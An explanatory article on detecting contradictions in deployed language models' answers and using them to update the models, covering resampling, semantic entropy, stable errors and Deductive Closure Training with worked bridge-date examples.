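# Updating deployed language models on their own detected inconsistencies

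## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn from its own contradictions?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The same model can give users different dates for the same event in different conversations. Several research groups have proposed using such contradictions to update the model. A model is probably unreliable where its answers disagree, so developers could find the disagreements, choose an answer to trust in each case, and update the model on it. The idea draws on active learning and self-training, two older machine learning methods that differ in where the trusted answer comes from.

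### Weights and hallucinations

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers set these weights and then release the model. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a particular use. This can involve examples for the model to imitate, or reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. At deployment, the developer puts the model into a product and opens it to users.

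After deployment, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe this as the classic arrangement in *Learning After Model Deployment* and object to it because a deployed system keeps encountering cases that its training did not cover. A user's correction changes only the text of that conversation, and the model has the same weights for the next user. Developers do update deployed models by fine-tuning them again or connecting them to a database of recent facts, but a user's correction is not automatically included in these updates.

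A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces hallucinations to both pre-training and later training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from data that states them. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pre-training data, the theory predicts that the pre-trained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training doesn't fix this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, which is never less than the zero for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on these tests produces a model that guesses.

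Language models state most of their guesses without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of overconfidence in language models, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was still a poor way to separate wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

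Asking a model the same question again can expose errors that the tone of a single answer hides. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each answer would look fine alone, but together they form an inconsistency, which is a set of outputs from one model that cannot all be right or that differ where they should agree. They are also a contradiction, a narrower term for an inconsistency between statements that cannot all be true.

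### Active learning and self-training

In machine learning, a label is the right answer attached to an example. Labelling can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites a report that marking up speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples are worth labelling. Usually, a rule picks examples from an unlabelled pool, a labeller labels them, and the model trains on the new labels. Settles calls the labeller, typically a person, the oracle. The cycle repeats until the money runs out or the people running it decide to stop.

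The standard rule for choosing which cases to label is uncertainty sampling, which picks those the model is least sure about. In a toy problem with 400 points in two classes, Settles got 70% accuracy by labelling 30 random points and 90% by labelling 30 points chosen by this rule. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty sampling was still dominant among 33 annotation projects that practitioners had run since 2020. Another rule, query-by-committee, trains several models and sends the labeller the cases on which they disagree. Looking for contradictions is much the same, except that it compares several answers from one model.

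Self-training adds labels without a labeller. A model trains on a small labelled set and then classifies the unlabelled cases. The cases it is most confident about are added to the training set, with its own predictions as their labels. These labels are called pseudo-labels, and training treats them as correct. Settles writes that active learning and the family of methods that includes self-training attack the same problem "from opposite directions". Self-training exploits what the model already seems to know, while active learning seeks out what it does not.

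Most research on active learning aims to reach a given score on a fixed test set with as few labels as possible. In *AutoNLU*, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021), who worked at Facebook on models that interpret requests to virtual assistants, objected that users' requests keep changing, so a fixed test set is the wrong target. They added that labels were often no longer scarce by the time a model reached production. They therefore used active learning to find errors instead. From a pool of about a million logged requests, they drew those with the lowest confidence and found four times as many failures as random sampling did. However, on 20,000 test examples, only 27% of the model's errors had an uncertainty score above one half. The model made most of its errors with high confidence, and selecting low-confidence requests will tend to miss those.

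### The update loop

Learning from contradictions in deployment takes five steps: detecting an inconsistency, selecting the cases worth acting on, labeling them, updating the model, and testing the result. To illustrate these steps, suppose an assistant says in one chat that a bridge opened in 1928 and in another that it opened in 1932, which is the correct year.

To detect the conflict, a program has to get both answers, either by searching the logs or by asking the model the question again in different words. It also has to check that they really conflict, because if one user asked about the road deck and the other about the railway line beneath it, both years could be right.

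A busy assistant will produce more conflicts than anyone can investigate, so a rule selects which ones to pursue. Sethi and colleagues ranked errors by frequency. A developer could instead rank them by possible harm, or use model assertions, which are hand-written checks that flag suspicious outputs. Let us suppose the rule selects the conflict about the bridge because a local school has set a quiz about it and the assistant gets the question forty times a day.

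Labelling gives the question an answer that training will treat as correct. For the bridge, that answer should be 1932, but nothing in the two chats shows that this is the right year. A label from elsewhere can also be wrong. For example, a person might copy the year from a plaque that marks the start of construction. Sethi and colleagues found that labelling errors were a surprisingly common source of the failures they investigated.

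"Update" can mean three different things. The developer can fine-tune the model on the bridge question with 1932 as the answer, which changes the model's weights. The developer can instead leave the weights alone and write the fact into a memory or document store, from which a search program retrieves it when someone asks about the bridge. Or the system can send the user a corrected reply and save nothing. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses "Self-Update" for both changes to a response and changes to the model itself. Readers of a claim of improvement need to know which kind of update happened, because if the system corrected only one reply, the next user may still get 1928.

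Editing a store can improve a model considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a model with frozen weights a store of short written rules, and the model could add to it after each of 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate on single attempts rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Without the solution, the model could record only what to avoid after a failure, because it could not verify the right action. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and their benchmark's feedback was always correct, which no real deployment can count on.

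They prefer a store because changing the weights requires training equipment, risks catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old abilities while a model trains on new material), and makes a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks necessary for each new version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes recording weight updates as measured departures from the released model, shows that an updated model does not automatically keep the properties certified in the original. In the paper's most damaging case, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on text from other domains rose from 28.67 to 71.0.

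So the loop needs its test step. The developer asks the updated model the bridge question in fresh wordings, including whether anyone could have driven across in 1930, then asks unrelated questions to check whether the repair has damaged anything else. How much can go wrong depends partly on the model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of one family edited their own weights. The model with 27 billion weights improved itself, those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves, and the one with 2 billion made no edit. The paper concludes that learning in use needs checks that use few resources, and rollbacks that restore the earlier weights when the test goes badly. Rollback is simpler with a document store, since someone can delete the entry.

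### Asking outside and deciding inside

The central difficulty is the labelling step. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The bridge may have opened in 1928, in 1932, or in some other year, and the three false birthdays show that a model can contradict itself without giving the right answer even once.

A majority vote doesn't reliably resolve a model's contradictions, because its most frequent answer can be wrong. Liang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how many full stops there are in the string ".!..!..!", which has five, and got the answers 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so its one correct answer would have lost a majority vote. A single trick question is little evidence of how often this happens.

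One design therefore takes the label from a source outside the model being trained, such as a person, a tool or a trusted document. In the bridge example, somebody checks the city's records and finds 1932. Kaymak and colleagues built a system of this kind for images rather than language. When their classifier detects an object unlike any it has learned, it requests a name from a human co-worker or another knowledgeable agent, then adds the object to a running average for that class. They considered letting a vision-language model help supply the names but left that for later work, because such a model cannot guarantee that the name is correct. Each request takes up the labeller's time, and they treat the need to keep requests infrequent as one of the main constraints on their method.

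The other design derives the label from the model's own outputs. Its simplest form is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer among several samples. Deductive Closure Training, a more elaborate form, checks an answer against other statements that the model generates. Neither needs an expert, so a developer can run them on far more questions than people could review. Both assume that agreement is a sign of truth, and Liang and colleagues call their version of this assumption "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". Suppose seven samples in ten give 1928 as the year the bridge opened. The vote makes 1928 the pseudo-label, and training the model towards it removes the contradiction. Training on 1932 would have removed it just as well, so a test that measured only whether the answers now agree would pass both updates.

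Learning from a contradiction is active learning in the strict sense only when the model asks an outside source to resolve it, because in active learning the algorithm picks the case and an oracle answers. Current usage is looser. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) counts methods in which a language model replaces the human labeller entirely. If the labeller is a different model, the older definition can be extended to cover it, since Settles already allowed the oracle to be a machine learning model. If the labeller is the model being trained, the method is an unusual kind of self-training. Ordinary self-training trains the model on its most confident predictions, whereas updating on contradictions starts with the cases where the model's answers conflict, which active learning would have sent to a person.

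## How are contradictions detected, and which errors do they miss?

Detecting a contradiction takes at least two outputs from a model and a rule for deciding whether they agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training language models to agree with themselves, write the rule as a consistency function. A relation R describes how the inputs are connected, and a relation S describes how the outputs ought to be connected as a result. If the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. The score is 0 if the model meets this condition and −1 if it does not:

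φ(x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₙ) = 1[R(x₁…xₙ) → S(y₁…yₙ)] − 1

The x's are inputs, the y's are outputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. For the bridge, R could be "both questions ask when this bridge opened" and S could be "both answers give the same year". If R is true, answers of 1928 and 1932 score −1. If one question is about the road deck and the other is about the railway line, R is false and the score is 0 whatever the model answers.

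Other choices of R and S give other checks. To test for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe, R pairs two versions of a question that differ only in the opinion the user reveals, and S requires the answers to have the same meaning. To test factual consistency, Pres and colleagues pair statements that contradict each other and require opposite verdicts on them. This rule wrongly penalizes a model when both statements are false. If a bridge opened in neither 1928 nor 1930, a model that correctly rejected both "the bridge opened in 1928" and "the bridge opened in 1930" would score −1. The rule works in the case Pres and colleagues describe, where the model has just learned that one of the two statements is true.

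A model that always repeats the same wrong date also scores 0, so Pres and colleagues want to combine training on the function with ordinary training on known answers.

### Asking the question again

The simplest way to get a second output is to repeat the question, as in the birthday example. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change. But two answers can differ in wording and still agree, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do.

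Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring disagreement between meanings. They drew ten answers to each question. A second language model then compared the answers, and two answers went into the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other being true as well. Finally they added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computed the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

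semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c. If developers can't see the model's probabilities, they can estimate P(c) with the share of samples in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues found worked about as well. If seven of ten samples date the bridge to 1928 and three to 1932, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten give 1928, which is wrong, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten gave the right year.

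Tests of semantic entropy covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, life sciences and school arithmetic. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random right answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm.

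Longer texts need an extra step, because a model asked for the same biography twice may describe the person's family one time and career the next without contradicting itself. Farquhar and colleagues broke each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and resampled the answers. This also worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

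### Asking it differently

Unlike resampling, a rewording check changes the question in ways that should not affect the answer. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with the options in a different order. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 29% in every format, with a spread of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed between formats on 52% of the questions. A question counts toward the 52% if the answers to any two formats differ, so adding formats can raise the figure but not lower it.

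One of their cases asked how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, so a rewording check would flag it. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, would pass the check because it chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that a successful rewording also reveals something about the repair.

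If rewording a question gets the right answer, the model could already produce that answer without any change to its weights or added information. The term "confabulation" can be misleading because papers define it differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur in every wording, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

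A developer can also show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the prompt contains the question, a possible answer, and the options "A. True" and "B. False", and the score is the probability the model gives to A. Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that also included the model's other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts, but the method still averaged only 0.698.

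Asking a model to state its confidence can work even worse. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put factual questions to the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47).

A model that gives an answer and then marks it false has contradicted itself across two tasks, and developers can fine-tune it on such mismatches.

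### Comparing claims with each other and with a source

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, built an early system for provoking and removing contradictions in longer texts. They had ChatGPT and three other models write encyclopedia-style descriptions. For each sentence, a small program extracted a fact and blanked out its last part, as in "He; was born; _", and the model wrote a new sentence to fill the gap. An analyser model then read both sentences, explained whether they contradicted each other, and answered yes or no.

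In one case, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. His Wikipedia page gives 1957. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so labeling the better one as true would often have produced a false label.

The system provoked a contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences by deliberately generating a conflicting sentence, so this figure doesn't measure how often sentences conflict in the text a user would read. When ChatGPT checked the pairs of sentences, 84.2% of those it flagged were real contradictions, and it found 83.2% of the contradictions that human annotators had marked. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, found only 25.1%. Detection used 79 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as writing the description.

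Mündler and colleagues then had the analyser edit out the conflicting details, which removed 89.5% of ChatGPT's contradictions. The sentence about Freeman became "William T. Freeman was born in the United States". This removed the wrong year without supplying the right one, and left ChatGPT's weights unchanged. The models are now three years old, so the prevalence figures are out of date.

Similar programs can compare an answer with a document. *HEDGE* (2025), a paper on hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, describes FactCC and SummaC as tools that use entailment to flag statements the evidence does not support. Because the document comes from outside the model, this check can catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided the document covers the point. Often no suitable document can be found. When Mündler and colleagues checked ChatGPT's contradictions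 against Wikipedia or web search results, they could not verify or refute 35.2% of them.

Giving a model retrieved documents before it answers reduces contradictions but does not eliminate them. On short factual questions, the share of ChatGPT's answers that the system flagged as contradictory fell from 18.2% to 12.7%. The remaining conflicts often arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the needed fact. Ganesh and colleagues add that retrieval is sensitive to wording, so it can introduce new inconsistencies even while lowering the overall error rate.

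### Refusing when five samples disagree

Pandey and colleagues tried resampling on the Apple model, which has roughly 3 billion weights. They used the version available to outside app developers and saw only the text it returned. They first asked whether users could spot the model's confident errors unaided. A classifier using 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and readability, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

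Their remedy was a wrapper, a program that sits between the model and the user. It draws five answers to each question and abstains when they disagree by more than a cut-off, which the researchers tuned on separate questions. On 76 questions with false premises, such as requests for details about something that does not exist, the share that got a confident invention fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. However, none of those questions has an answer, so a program that refused every question would have done even better.

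The wrapper also blocks some right answers. On 103 ordinary factual questions, the model alone gave 44 right answers and 59 confident wrong ones (57.3%). With the wrapper, it gave 24 right answers and 5 confident wrong ones (4.9%), and refused the other 74 questions. Accuracy on the questions answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but only 28.2% of the questions were answered. In an update loop, the 74 refusals would be the cases to label.

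This was a small test of one model at one cut-off, and Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of the model they used. It does show that disagreement among samples can help identify wrong answers even when the model's stated confidence is uninformative. However, five wrong answers still passed because their samples agreed enough to meet the cut-off.

### Stable errors

A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples and wordings, so no contradiction appears. Tan and colleagues measured repetition across samples only. They took the model's most likely answer, drew 15 more at random, and counted an error as stable if all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as the models grew, while stable errors held steady or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer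 errors, but resampling would miss a greater share of them. This trend may not extend to the far larger models now in use.

How common stable errors are depends heavily on the definition. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) drew three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and counted an error as stable if at least two answers agreed. When agreement was measured by shared words, 16% to 77% of hallucinations were stable, depending on the model and question set. The range fell to between 7% and 56% when the answers had to entail each other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied a much stricter test to Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples.

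These figures are compatible, since two matching answers out of three is a far weaker requirement than ten out of ten. All of them come from repeating each question in the same words, so rewording the questions might expose some of the errors counted as stable.

The stability of a wrong answer depends on the model as well as the question. Darshan and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream, two models that produce text by filling in masked words over many passes, on 347 questions that both got wrong. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of them and Dream on 84. Only 67 questions were in both groups. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

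Tan and colleagues measured how much worse detectors perform on stable errors. The ranges below are AUROC scores across four models and two question sets. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, using answers marked right or wrong.

| Detector | Varying errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
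| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the detectors in the table that need no training, semantic entropy performs best when errors vary. When errors are stable, it performs worst of all the detectors, and its score often falls below 0.5. Stable errors by definition do not vary, while some right answers vary a little, so semantic entropy rates the errors as less likely to be wrong than those right answers.

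The second model helps because models tend to make different stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. The gain still depends on labelled examples, and a probe trained on one set of questions did worse on another.

Other researchers have tried to expose these errors without a second model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* trains the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that semantic entropy can detect the uncertainty. Consistency training reduces this variation, which could make errors harder to detect this way. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on a static reading of the model's internal state also fail on stubborn errors, and proposes a measure based on gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights.

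### Is consistency almost correctness?

How closely consistency tracks correctness depends on the subject, though Liang and colleagues assume that consistency is "almost" correctness. Ganesh and colleagues compared Med-HALT with TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human falsehoods. Models had 25% to 30% accuracy on both, but their errors on Med-HALT mostly varied with the format, while those on TruthfulQA mostly did not. Ganesh and colleagues concluded that existing detectors mainly detect consistency. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of correctness where the training data repeats a popular mistake.

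A comparison of ten models gives further reason for doubt. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had each model produce something to a specification and later judge whether its own output met it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to solve it. Mancoridis and Hitzig averaged each model's results across 12 such tests and compared the average with how often the model reproduced clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

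Models with higher self-agreement also reproduced more of the known mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for their scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). Moving from chance-level to perfect self-agreement would roughly triple the estimated odds of reproducing a mistake. Within a single model, the relationship disappeared (p = 0.66), and the model did not make more of the known mistakes on the medical concepts it handled most consistently.

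The study covers only ten models and doesn't experimentally change any of them, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Much of the effect also comes from one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that readily approves incomplete reasoning might also omit safety warnings from medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated self-consistency from a general tendency to say yes. Their result is a good reason not to choose a model for its self-consistency alone, but it isn't evidence that making a given model more consistent would make it less accurate.

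To see how stable errors affect an update loop, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a developer resamples every question.

| | Answer varies | Answer does not vary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The detector flags the 220 answers that vary. Of these, 120 (55%) are errors, which make up 60% of the 200 errors overall. Agreement is some evidence of correctness here, since 90% of the unflagged answers are right, compared with 80% of all answers.

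If an expert repairs every flagged case perfectly and the update damages nothing else, accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, and 80 errors remain. Darshan and colleagues measured shares of stable errors from 7% to 77%, which would leave between 14 and 154 errors here. Better labels for the flagged cases can't reduce these numbers, because the labeller never sees the stable errors. If the developer then treats agreement as proof and trains on the unflagged answers too, the update may reinforce the stable errors.

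## How can a model turn a contradiction into a training label?

A person could settle the contradiction about the bridge by looking up when it opened. Several research groups have instead had the model choose the label by testing which answer fits better with its other statements.

### Checking a claim against its consequences

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea that models may be better at judging how statements relate than at judging whether a single statement is true. For example, a model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly once the prompt states that he lived from 1889 to 1977. It can also recognise that these dates contradict the claim that he lived in the 21st century. The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set plus everything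 that follows from it, and Deductive Closure Training is meant to move a model's answers towards such a set. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, so the scores are dated.

The procedure begins with a seed claim, such as "the bridge opened in 1928". From separate prompts, the model then generates implications of the seed, such as "the bridge was open in 1930", and similar-looking claims that contradict it, such as "the bridge opened in 1932".

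The model then scores every claim separately, using a true-or-false prompt like those described earlier, which gives a probability that the claim is true. An assignment T marks every claim as true (t = 1) or false (t = 0). Its probability is the product of the separate scores:

p(T) = ∏ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is a claim and tⱼ is its mark. This product ignores logic, so a second term rules out any assignment that breaks a relation with the seed:

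c(T) = ∏ 1[t₀ → tᵢ] × ∏ 1[t₀ → not tₖ]

The first product runs over the implications and the second over the contradictions. The seed's mark is t₀, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The procedure picks the most probable consistent assignment, which is the one with the highest c(T) × p(T). Fine-tuning then maximises Σ tⱼ log p(rⱼ), which makes the claims marked true more probable and leaves out the rest. For tests that ask whether a claim is true, Akyürek and colleagues also train on the rejected claims, with "False" as the answer.

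There are eight ways to assign true or false to a seed, one implication and one contradiction, and five of them are consistent. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so only one assignment is consistent. If the seed is false, the other two statements can each be true or false, which gives the other four. For example, a bridge that did not open in 1928 may or may not have been open in 1930.

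The table shows this calculation for two versions of the bridge. In both, the model gives the seed a probability of 0.6. For rejecting the seed, the table lists only the most probable of the four surviving assignments.

| | "Was open in 1930" | "Opened in 1932" | Keep the seed | Reject the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 |
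| Second version | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 |

In the first version, the procedure rejects 1928, even though the model rated it more likely true than false, and trains the model on 1932. In the second, it keeps 1928 and also trains the model on the false implication, which reinforces the original error and adds another. The procedure cannot distinguish the two versions because in both it selects the most probable consistent set of answers, even though that set is wrong in the second.

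The formula also means that related claims can count against a seed but never in its favour. When the seed is marked false, every other claim can take its more probable mark. When the seed is marked true, it forces a mark on each of them, and the forced mark is at best the more probable one. A seed with a probability below 0.5 is therefore always marked false. If the seed were the correct year, 1932, and the model gave it a probability of 0.45, it would be marked false however well supported its implications were.

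The check also compares claims only with the seed. Suppose the model rejects 1928 and gives "opened in 1932" a score of 0.9 and "opened in 1935" a score of 0.6. Both would go into the training set as true, although they contradict each other. Akyürek and colleagues mention wider graphs of related claims as a possible extension, but tested only this single layer.

### Where the gain came from

The main test was CREAK, a set of true and false claims about entities such as people and places. Akyürek and colleagues got seeds without outside help by prompting the model ten times for ten varied claims and removing the duplicates. They averaged each result over three runs.

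| Method | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on seed claims only | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| Adding implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| Full procedure | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| Full procedure, with the model double-checking each relation | 83.7% ± 2.2 |

The full procedure gained 11.8 points over prompting, but training on the seeds alone, which is ordinary self-training, gained 8.3. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with facts, because training on 93 claims also gives the model practice at the true-or-false test, while the untrained model saw only four examples.

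The other 3.5 points are less certain, because there were only three runs and the error bars are wide. The seeds-only version was not significantly worse than the best one, but the version without the consistency step was. Adding hundreds of unchecked implications and contradictions did not help and may have hurt, so the consistency step seems to help mostly by keeping bad generated text out of the training set.

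When Akyürek and colleagues read through 100 implications and contradictions from a related experiment, only 74 were valid. Double-checking left 33, of which 27 were valid. An invalid relation can lead the model to reject a true statement or accept a false one. For example, if the model wrongly thinks that opening in 1932 implies the bridge has a tram line, and knows that it has none, it may reject the correct year.

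A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". A model that labels both claims true contradicts itself. Labeling both false is also an error. The paper does not report how often this happened, but the share of such pairs can be calculated from the accuracies it reports.

| | Both called true | Both called false | Both right |
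|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Full procedure | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

The model trained with contradictions but no implications classified the fewest pairs as both true, but it got no more pairs right than the model trained on the seeds alone. It classified nearly all the pairs that were no longer "both true" as "both false" instead. A developer who counted only the pairs classified as both true would have ranked this version best of the four.

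### Repairing the answer and leaving the weights alone

The same reasoning can run when a user asks a question, without updating the model's weights. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner et al., 2023) uses belief-graph repair, in which a program links claims by the implications and contradictions between them, then changes the model's answers where they are inconsistent.

Akyürek and colleagues built a similar baseline. Llama-2-7B generated implications and contradictions of each test claim, and the program found the most probable consistent assignment of truth values and reported the claim's value in it. The baseline scored 77.7% on CREAK. Earlier systems used a specialised model to generate the graph, so this score doesn't apply to Kassner and colleagues' system.

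Training did better in a matching setup, where the model could see the test claims but not their labels. The best version of Deductive Closure Training reached 85.5%, but the model reached 84.5% by training only on statements it had written about the same topics, with no implications or contradictions. Adding implications and contradictions without double-checking them lowered the score to 80.3%.

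If a deployed system repairs contradictions at answer time, it has to rebuild the graph whenever someone asks about the bridge. However, a wrong repair affects only one reply, while a wrong training label can affect every later user.

### When the procedure is guaranteed to help

It may seem odd that a model can become more accurate by training on its own text. Akyürek and colleagues prove that it can under two conditions. Take a question that the model answers correctly with probability b. First, the seeds must be correct with probability at least p\*. Second, putting a correct seed in the prompt must raise the model's average chance of answering the question correctly to at least b/p\*. Then:

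accuracy after training ≥ p\* × accuracy given a correct seed ≥ b

Suppose the seeds are right 80% of the time and the model answers the bridge question correctly 60% of the time. For the proof to guarantee that training doesn't lower accuracy, a correct seed, such as the year work on the bridge began, must raise the chance of a correct answer to at least 0.6/0.8 = 75%. If it raises the chance to 85%, accuracy after training is at least 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%. The proof is deliberately conservative in assuming that the other 20% of seeds, which are wrong, never lead to a right answer.

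The guarantee can't apply to some questions. If the model already answers a question correctly 85% of the time and its seeds are right 80% of the time, a correct seed would have to raise that accuracy above 100%. For a question with a stable error, the baseline might be 2%. A correct seed then only has to raise accuracy to 2.5%, which is easy, but the guaranteed accuracy is still about 2%.

The theorem also describes a simpler procedure than the experiments used. It assumes one implication per seed, training to convergence on an unlimited supply of seeds, and no consistency check. It therefore covers self-training on related text but can't explain how checking for contradictions improves labels. The theorem's first condition relies on the idea that a model tends to be right about the questions it most readily generates, because they were common in its training data. Akyürek and colleagues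 point to TruthfulQA as a contrary case, since common questions can have common wrong answers.

### Starting from a trusted fact

If someone has checked the city's records, the procedure doesn't need to choose between the years. It treats the verified claim, called the trusted seed, as true, discards any generated claim that conflicts with it, and trains on the seed and its implications. The label then comes from outside the model, and the model is used to extend the correction to related questions.

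Plain fine-tuning is poor at teaching a model the consequences of new facts. Akyürek and colleagues tested it with invented facts from MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions combine a new fact with things the model should already know. They compared it with Deductive Closure Training, which trains on the facts' consequences, and MeLLo, which keeps the facts in an external memory. With ten new facts, fine-tuning on the facts alone gave 0.7% correct answers, the best version of Deductive Closure Training gave 41.7%, and MeLLo gave 15.3%. With 1,000 new facts, the scores were 4.1%, 15.4% and 11.4%, respectively. Training on consequences helped a lot, but its advantage over external memory shrank as the number of new facts grew.

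Another test measured whether the model could reverse facts it had learned. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements that named a celebrity's parent, the model correctly named the celebrity from the parent in 2.2% of cases. Training on generated implications raised this to 48.3%, while accuracy at naming the parent from the celebrity fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

A model can generate false statements from a true seed. In a hand-checked sample from the MQuAKE tests, only 30% to 36% of the generated statements strictly followed from the new fact, although most were plausible. For example, the model wrote that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was born in Finland after it was given the invented fact that he plays pesäpallo, a sport popular there. A correction about the bridge could likewise produce a plausible but false statement about who built it.

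### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, discard contradictions rather than trying to settle them. The model generates an answer and then validates it in a separate prompt. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

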